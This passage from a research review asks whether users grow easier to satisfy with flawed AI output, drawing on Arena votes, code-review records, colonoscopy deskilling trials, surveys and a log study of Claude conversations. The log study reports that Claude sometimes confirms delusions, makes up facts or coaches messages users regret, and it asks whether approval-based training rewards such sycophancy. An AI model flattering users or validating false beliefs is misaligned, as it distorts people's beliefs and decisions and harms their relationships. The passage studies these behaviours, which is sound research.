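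### What remains of the lower-expectations prediction

These voters became harder to satisfy over this period, the opposite of the prediction. But we can't tell from the votes whether they set a higher threshold or checked more closely for faults. A higher threshold would directly contradict the idea that expectations fall. Closer checking would contradict the idea that users stop noticing faults, but the threshold could still have stayed level or even dropped a little. Closer checking should also have helped voters pick out the stronger model, so the flat ranking slightly favors the higher threshold. This evidence is weak because a higher threshold also changes which comparisons still produce a winner.

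Adaptation-level theory allows expectations to fall. If people spent months with worse answers, their reference level should drop, but voters in 2023 and 2024 saw answers get better. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would give people stronger or weaker AI for similar tasks, then have everyone rate the same saved answers. Ratings from the people given the weaker AI would test whether expectations fall, which the existing evidence does not.

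Arena's voters are also unusual because they chose to spend time comparing chatbots, and the site kept showing them new ones. A man who uses one assistant for letters and recipes might instead expect answers of quality 8 because of advertisements, and get answers of quality 6. As he gets used to the assistant, his reference level should fall toward 6, and answers that once disappointed him will satisfy him. He becomes easier to satisfy only until his expectations match the quality he gets.

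That adjustment could be one reason people in Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial rated a single chatbot more competent with each session, though learning how to use it would also raise their ratings.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a way to collect votes in a setting closer to ordinary use. The system occasionally invites people in the middle of a conversation to compare two answers, one of them from the model they have been talking to. They can vote that both are good or both are bad. A year of such votes on unchanged models could show whether ordinary users also become harsher. The researchers would need to track users who leave. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) recommends following the same users for 6 to 12 months, because average satisfaction can rise when dissatisfied users leave.

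### Arena votes since 2024

Later votes at first seem to show the opposite. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026), a member of Arena's staff, reported how often people rejected both answers when two of the 25 best models were compared. The rate was between 17% and 20% before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became available. It then fell to about 12%, and to about 9% in the most recent data.

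The models behind these figures changed over time, so the figures reflect changes in both the voters and the answers. In 2023 and 2024, answers improved and voters judged them more harshly, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Since then, quality seems to have risen faster than standards, but standards may have kept rising, leveled off or fallen.

The pattern across subjects suggests that better answers explain much of the decline. Rejections fell sharply in mathematics, from a starting rate of 25–27%, but much less in creative writing. Medicine, finance and law also improved less than quantitative subjects. If voters had simply become more lenient, rejections should have fallen by similar amounts in every subject. Gostev believes people's expectations have shifted and they now ask for harder things.

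Changes to the site make comparisons over time even harder. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that a new interface, launched in May 2025, lets people continue a conversation after voting and passes the winning answer to the next two models. About 30% of the votes in its data came from these later rounds. The shares of hard requests and coding requests also rose substantially. Part of the rise in hard requests may come from LMArena's switch to a labeling model that recognizes more of them. If requests really got harder, the falling rejection rate understates how much the answers improved. Repeating Chen and colleagues' analysis on models that stayed fixed through 2025 and 2026 would show whether voters' expectations changed.

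### Tolerance of flawed AI output at work

Decisions at work have consequences that Arena votes lack, and software projects keep detailed records of such decisions. A contributor proposes a change to a project's shared code in a pull request, and a reviewer approves it, asks for corrections or just comments. AI agents now submit pull requests too, so the records can show whether reviewers become more lenient toward the agents.

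*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes in the first seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The AI-written changes had not become shorter either.

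This looks like the predicted drift, but the study lacks the fixed models that make the Arena result convincing. The companies updated their agents during 2025, and if the code improved, reviewers should approve more changes and comment less. Yu and colleagues report that approval rose with the number of AI-written changes a person had reviewed rather than with the date, but this is a weak check because both increase together for any one reviewer. They lean toward habituation but acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality directly.

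A second analysis of the same reviews weakens the case for habituation. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) confirmed the rise in approval but found that the comments people wrote stayed about as long, as specific and as likely to suggest a correction as before. Reviewers who had stopped paying attention would probably have written vaguer comments. But some may have stopped commenting altogether, which this comparison would not detect.

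Other records suggest that oversight has become stricter. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the AI-written changes that projects accepted in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. Both trends could be real, because a project can require human review of every change while its reviewers become quicker to approve. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that some results in this field reverse under equally reasonable methods. For instance, AI-written code gets either more or less independent review than human-written code, depending on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as a reviewer.

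Reviewers do not generally start out with a lower standard for AI-written code. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), they were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if AI had written it than if a person had, even when the code had passed its automated tests. This held for all eight kinds of change in the survey. For reorganizing existing code, 146 people rated the AI-written version lower and 21 rated it higher.

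People's survey answers may differ from their reactions to actual code. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that AI agents repeated existing code more than human programmers did, yet reviewers expressed less anger and disgust toward the agents' changes. The paper suggests that reviewers may be less vigilant because the code looks correct and often passes tests. They may also see no point in getting angry at a machine. Neither study followed people over time, so they describe current attitudes rather than changes in them.

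*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed developers for six months and found conflicting accounts. One developer recalled being much more cautious and checking more facts six months earlier. Another reported now spending more time working out whether the code was correct, secure and easy to maintain. An average across all users could hide both kinds of change.

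Outside programming, many people are impatient with AI output that a colleague has not checked. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports that 187 survey respondents (19%) described having to verify, trim or redo such work. Some took stock phrases as a sign that nobody had read the text, and trusted the sender less. Unlike these recipients, the senders presumably thought the output was good enough to pass on, perhaps because checking it would have taken time and mistakes would mostly cause trouble for someone else.

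## Usage logs, clinical records and surveys

Companies hold records of millions of conversations with assistants, far more than any experiment could collect, from people who had their own reasons for asking. But users decide when to use an assistant, what to ask and whether to rate the answer, so any pattern in these records can have several causes. Privacy rules also often limit analysts to single conversations, which can't show how a person changes over time.

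### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Because transcripts seldom reveal what someone's values are, the researchers had a language model rate each conversation's potential to disempower the user, from none to severe.

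They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The severe rates below are for the December sample and come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last two columns use the rated conversations to compare the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average.

| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | How often severe | Ratings when the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings when the harm seemed to have happened |
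|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up facts | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | The user hands all moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Milder cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. The potential was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The rates are approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always confused "mild" with "moderate" would pass.

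These categories overlap only partly with the four candidates for drift. Sharma and colleagues don't count a loss of skill as disempowering in itself, such as when someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They rated reliance separately and found it severe in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. In a severe case, the user seemed unable to get through the day without Claude. Someone like Mira might hand over every lease without comparing the result with what she could write herself. She would probably never mention this to the assistant, so her reliance wouldn't show up in the logs.

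### Ratings before and after people act

The above-average ratings are the most direct evidence on whether users are easy to satisfy. In the typical conversation with potential to distort beliefs, the user sought confirmation, Claude gave it emphatically, and the user built on it. Ratings were higher in every subject area, so the difference isn't only due to people rating personal conversations more kindly than failed programming attempts.

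But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask "am I wrong?" hoping to hear "no" may be more generous with their ratings in general. Even if validation does raise ratings, the cause could be a fixed bias that users already had, like the bias toward confident answers in the experiments.

Some transcripts contain signs that a user acted on Claude's help and regretted it. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately and said the message hadn't sounded like them. Signs of regretted or inauthentic actions appeared in 0.018% of the December conversations, and signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%.

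Anthropic stresses in its summary that ratings fall once users appear to have acted. This is partly circular, because the researchers often recognized these cases by the user's regret, and a person who has just expressed regret is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The researchers would have missed people who were pleased with how a message turned out, as well as people who regretted it but never returned to the conversation. We therefore can't infer from this finding how often people who act on such advice come to regret it.

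People who had adopted false beliefs were the exception. They kept giving above-average ratings, and most said they still held the beliefs, even though some had ended relationships or lost money. Asking users for a rating later would catch a message that goes wrong more reliably than a false belief, because the message soon brings an angry reply, while a belief in a conspiracy may never be clearly refuted.

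The logs show one kind of change in individual users, but only within a conversation. In most of the groups of conversations with potential to distort beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, with users adding new claims to those Claude had already confirmed. Conversations in which users asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages mostly stayed at the same level. A user who accepts stranger claims at the end of a conversation than at the beginning may have become easier to convince, but the logs can't show whether that change lasts into the next conversation.

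### A rise with several explanations

In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It stayed below 10% throughout. This is what one would expect to see if users were gradually deferring more to the assistant, but Sharma and colleagues list other explanations that they could not rule out:

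- Different people may have started using Claude or rating its answers.
- Users may have become more comfortable discussing personal troubles.
- Newer models may have behaved differently. The rise began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months instead of appearing all at once.
- As models improved, fewer people may have complained about simple failures, leaving a larger share of ratings for everything else.

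Under the last explanation, the share of rated conversations that are disempowering can rise even if those conversations don't change. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about broken code. If better models cut those complaints to 150 and nothing else changes, the disempowering share rises from 5% to 6.7%.

A shift toward riskier subjects explains only part of the rise, since the rates also rose within those subjects. Anthropic also reports in its summary that successive models have become less sycophantic. If that holds in everyday use, increasingly flattering models are an unlikely cause. The remaining explanations are changes in who uses Claude, how they use it and what they rate. Researchers would need records that link conversations from the same people to tell whether individuals had come to defer more.

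### Would training reward these conversations?

The recommender prediction applies only if users' approval also affects training. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts, such as requests for a verdict on someone's character, that invited a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each prompt. The researchers picked the answer that the preference model scored highest, first from a few answers, then from more, and finally from all 32. Picking from a larger set imitates stronger training.

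Stronger selection with this preference model barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The model therefore lacked the bias toward such answers found in users' thumbs ratings, but it did little to screen them out. Rewarding the thumbs ratings directly might give a worse result, as happened in the experiments that trained models on simulated users' approval.

The test is limited because its prompts are unlike ordinary requests. The researchers chose them because a different model, instructed to be disempowering, had often complied with them. Picking the best of 32 answers also optimizes less strongly than a full training run can. And a flat average could hide a rise on some prompts and a fall on others, as Shapira and colleagues found for sycophancy.

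### Checking finished-looking work

Scrutiny is hard to observe in a log because much of it happens in the user's head. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) looked for visible signs of it in 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each, all from one week in January 2026. A language model searched each conversation for 11 behaviors, such as stating a goal or checking a fact.

In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, meaning a finished piece of work such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave more instructions and did less visible checking:

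| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several rounds | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Noticed missing context | −5.2 |

People questioned Claude's reasoning less often in conversations with artifacts, even though they more often refined the work over several rounds. This makes the drop more striking than its size suggests, because in the whole sample, people who refined the work this way were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not.

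One explanation is that users see no need to check work that looks finished. In the acceptance rule, good presentation would then lower *s*, the share of faults a user notices, as an authoritative tone did for Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. Anthropic offers two other explanations. Facts may matter less for the layout of a web page than for a legal question, and people may check artifacts outside the conversation. A programmer who runs the code and sees it fail has checked it more thoroughly than one who asks Claude to explain its reasoning, but only the request for an explanation appears in the conversation.

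These findings don't show that users have changed, because they come from comparing conversations with and without artifacts in the same week. The same person could have had both kinds, and if they check essays less closely than explanations, they may have done so since they first used an assistant.

Anthropic plans to compare new users with experienced ones, which would come closer to measuring drift but could still mislead. Suppose 40 of 100 new users check facts and 60 don't. Over six months, 30 of the checkers quit because they keep finding mistakes, and 20 of the non-checkers leave for unrelated reasons. Only 10 of the remaining 50 users check facts, so the rate has fallen from 40% to 20% even though nobody has changed their habits.

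Logs that follow the same people, like the code-review records in *Habituation at the Gate*, avoid this problem. But a rising approval rate is still ambiguous if the assistant has changed. Suppose a coding agent proposes 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and a developer approves 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the faulty ones, for a total of 78. If a new version proposes only 5 faulty changes in 100, the developer will approve 87 even though both approval rates stay the same.

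Tracking approved changes over time could help to distinguish these cases. In the example, 6 of the first 78 approved changes are faulty, or 7.7%, and with the better agent this falls to 1.7%. If the agent had stayed the same and the developer had begun to approve 97.5% of sound changes and 60% of faulty ones, 13.3% of the 90 approved changes would be faulty. A company that recorded which changes developers later had to undo could look for a rise in both approvals and reversals, though it would underestimate the problem if some faults stayed hidden.

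### Doctors who used an AI detector

Hospitals keep better records of mistakes than AI assistants do, and one of the most discussed findings about lost skill comes from hospital records. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system to detect adenomas (summarized in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). After the system was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

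The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working unaided, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterward, a fall of 6 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, that they found per examination hardly changed.

The main objection is that the two groups of patients may have differed. Zhou notes that the study does not make clear whether random assignment put every later patient in the group without AI. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and doctors find fewer growths when they examine faster. However, the later group contained more men, who were more likely to have adenomas found, which should have raised the detection rate. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for such recorded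 differences.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the finding but interpret it differently. They argue that doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths may move their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails, for example through regular practice with it switched off. Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is genuine.

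A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimeters or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

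| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's unaided detection changed reliably between the first phase and the last. The less experienced group's overall rate was higher in the last phase, at 36.3%, but the increase disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. Three doctors with low detection rates did few examinations in that phase, which raised the group's overall rate.

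The Norwegian trial isn't a direct replication of the Polish study. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimeters, so it could have missed a decline in spotting small ones. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about 5 points, close to the Polish result. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have masked a loss.

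Pedersen and colleagues cite another study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady over three years, although ordinary learning could have hidden a decline there too. Sánchez (2026) reviews the effects of AI on doctors' diagnoses in *Augmentation or erosion?* and classes the Polish finding as a signal that needs confirming. That seems right, because the later evidence suggests no lasting loss but doesn't rule one out.

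Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, in which viewers' eyes traveled less across the screen when the AI was on. Someone who gets used to waiting for the AI's marks may search less when there are none, which is a plausible explanation for the loss. That would be a fall in scrutiny of the bowel, not of the AI's work. The Polish study measured what doctors missed when working without the AI, but did not test whether they had become readier to accept its mistakes.

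The AI was also an image detector that marks suspicious areas on a screen. It doesn't hold conversations, write explanations or flatter anyone. If it did weaken doctors' skills, it did so by taking over part of their work, which AI assistants also do. The finding provides no evidence about training on approval.

### What people say about their own thinking

Researchers can use surveys to study things that leave no record, such as how hard someone thought about an answer. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least weekly. Those with more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

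This pattern may reflect good judgment. A person who trusts the AI to fix the grammar of an email has little reason to think hard about the result. It could also reflect differences between respondents, because someone who enjoys checking things may both trust the AI less and think more. Since people were surveyed only once, the results can't show that using AI reduced anyone's critical thinking.

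Self-reports are especially weak evidence of lost skill. People can report how much effort they made, but less effort doesn't mean less ability. They can also learn less without noticing, as the Turkish students with unrestricted access to AI did. Or they may feel less capable because they compare themselves with a fast and fluent assistant, even if they have lost no skill.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university of applied sciences three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. The share who felt able to check the answer to a difficult problem rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%.

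These percentages come from three small surveys, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Some people dropped out or joined between surveys, so the first and last groups differed. The fall from 85.7% to 68.1% corresponds to about 18 of 21 people in the first survey and 15 of 22 in the last. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. The share of students also grew from 43% to 61%, and students may feel less sure of themselves than staff.

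The surveys also included four mathematical problems, and people's accuracy on them changed little from one survey to the next (75%, 76% and 72%). These figures don't measure unaided skill either, because participants could consult ChatGPT. On the hardest problem in the last survey, 94% of those who judged ChatGPT's solution thought it was correct, but only 48% of all submitted answers were correct. Hümmer and colleagues present this as a large gap between belief and performance, but the first figure covers only people who used ChatGPT and the second also includes people who did not, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

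Even a real loss of confidence would not necessarily make people easier to satisfy, since they might get help with checking. In the surveys, the share who used AI to check whether something was correct rose from 52% to 70%, which suggests that some may have turned to it for this help. If people ask an assistant to check an assistant's work, *s* depends partly on how well the check finds faults in that work.

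### Problematic use a year later

Suh and colleagues followed up with the participants in their five-week experiment a year later, and 114 of the 149 completed a new survey. It measured problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with other parts of life. Scores were low, averaging 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint.

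People who had said a year earlier that they used AI for company or to escape their problems scored about half a point higher on problematic use than those who had not. Using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties accounted for most of the link between wanting company from AI and later problematic use, and how often people used AI accounted for much less.

The researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so these results can't show whether anyone's score had risen, only who scored higher. They asked about emotional use in the same survey, and the scale for problematic use also covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so some of the link could come from asking similar questions twice. The people who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental health condition, so the survey may have missed some of the people with the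 most serious problems.

The follow-up also provides more direct evidence on drift. A year later, the people who had used an assistant daily in the experiment did not differ reliably from the comparison group in problematic use, dependence on AI, attitudes to it or reasons for using it. With groups of 69 and 45 people, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. A large lasting effect of those five weeks is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one. Both groups were also free to use AI as they liked for the rest of the year.
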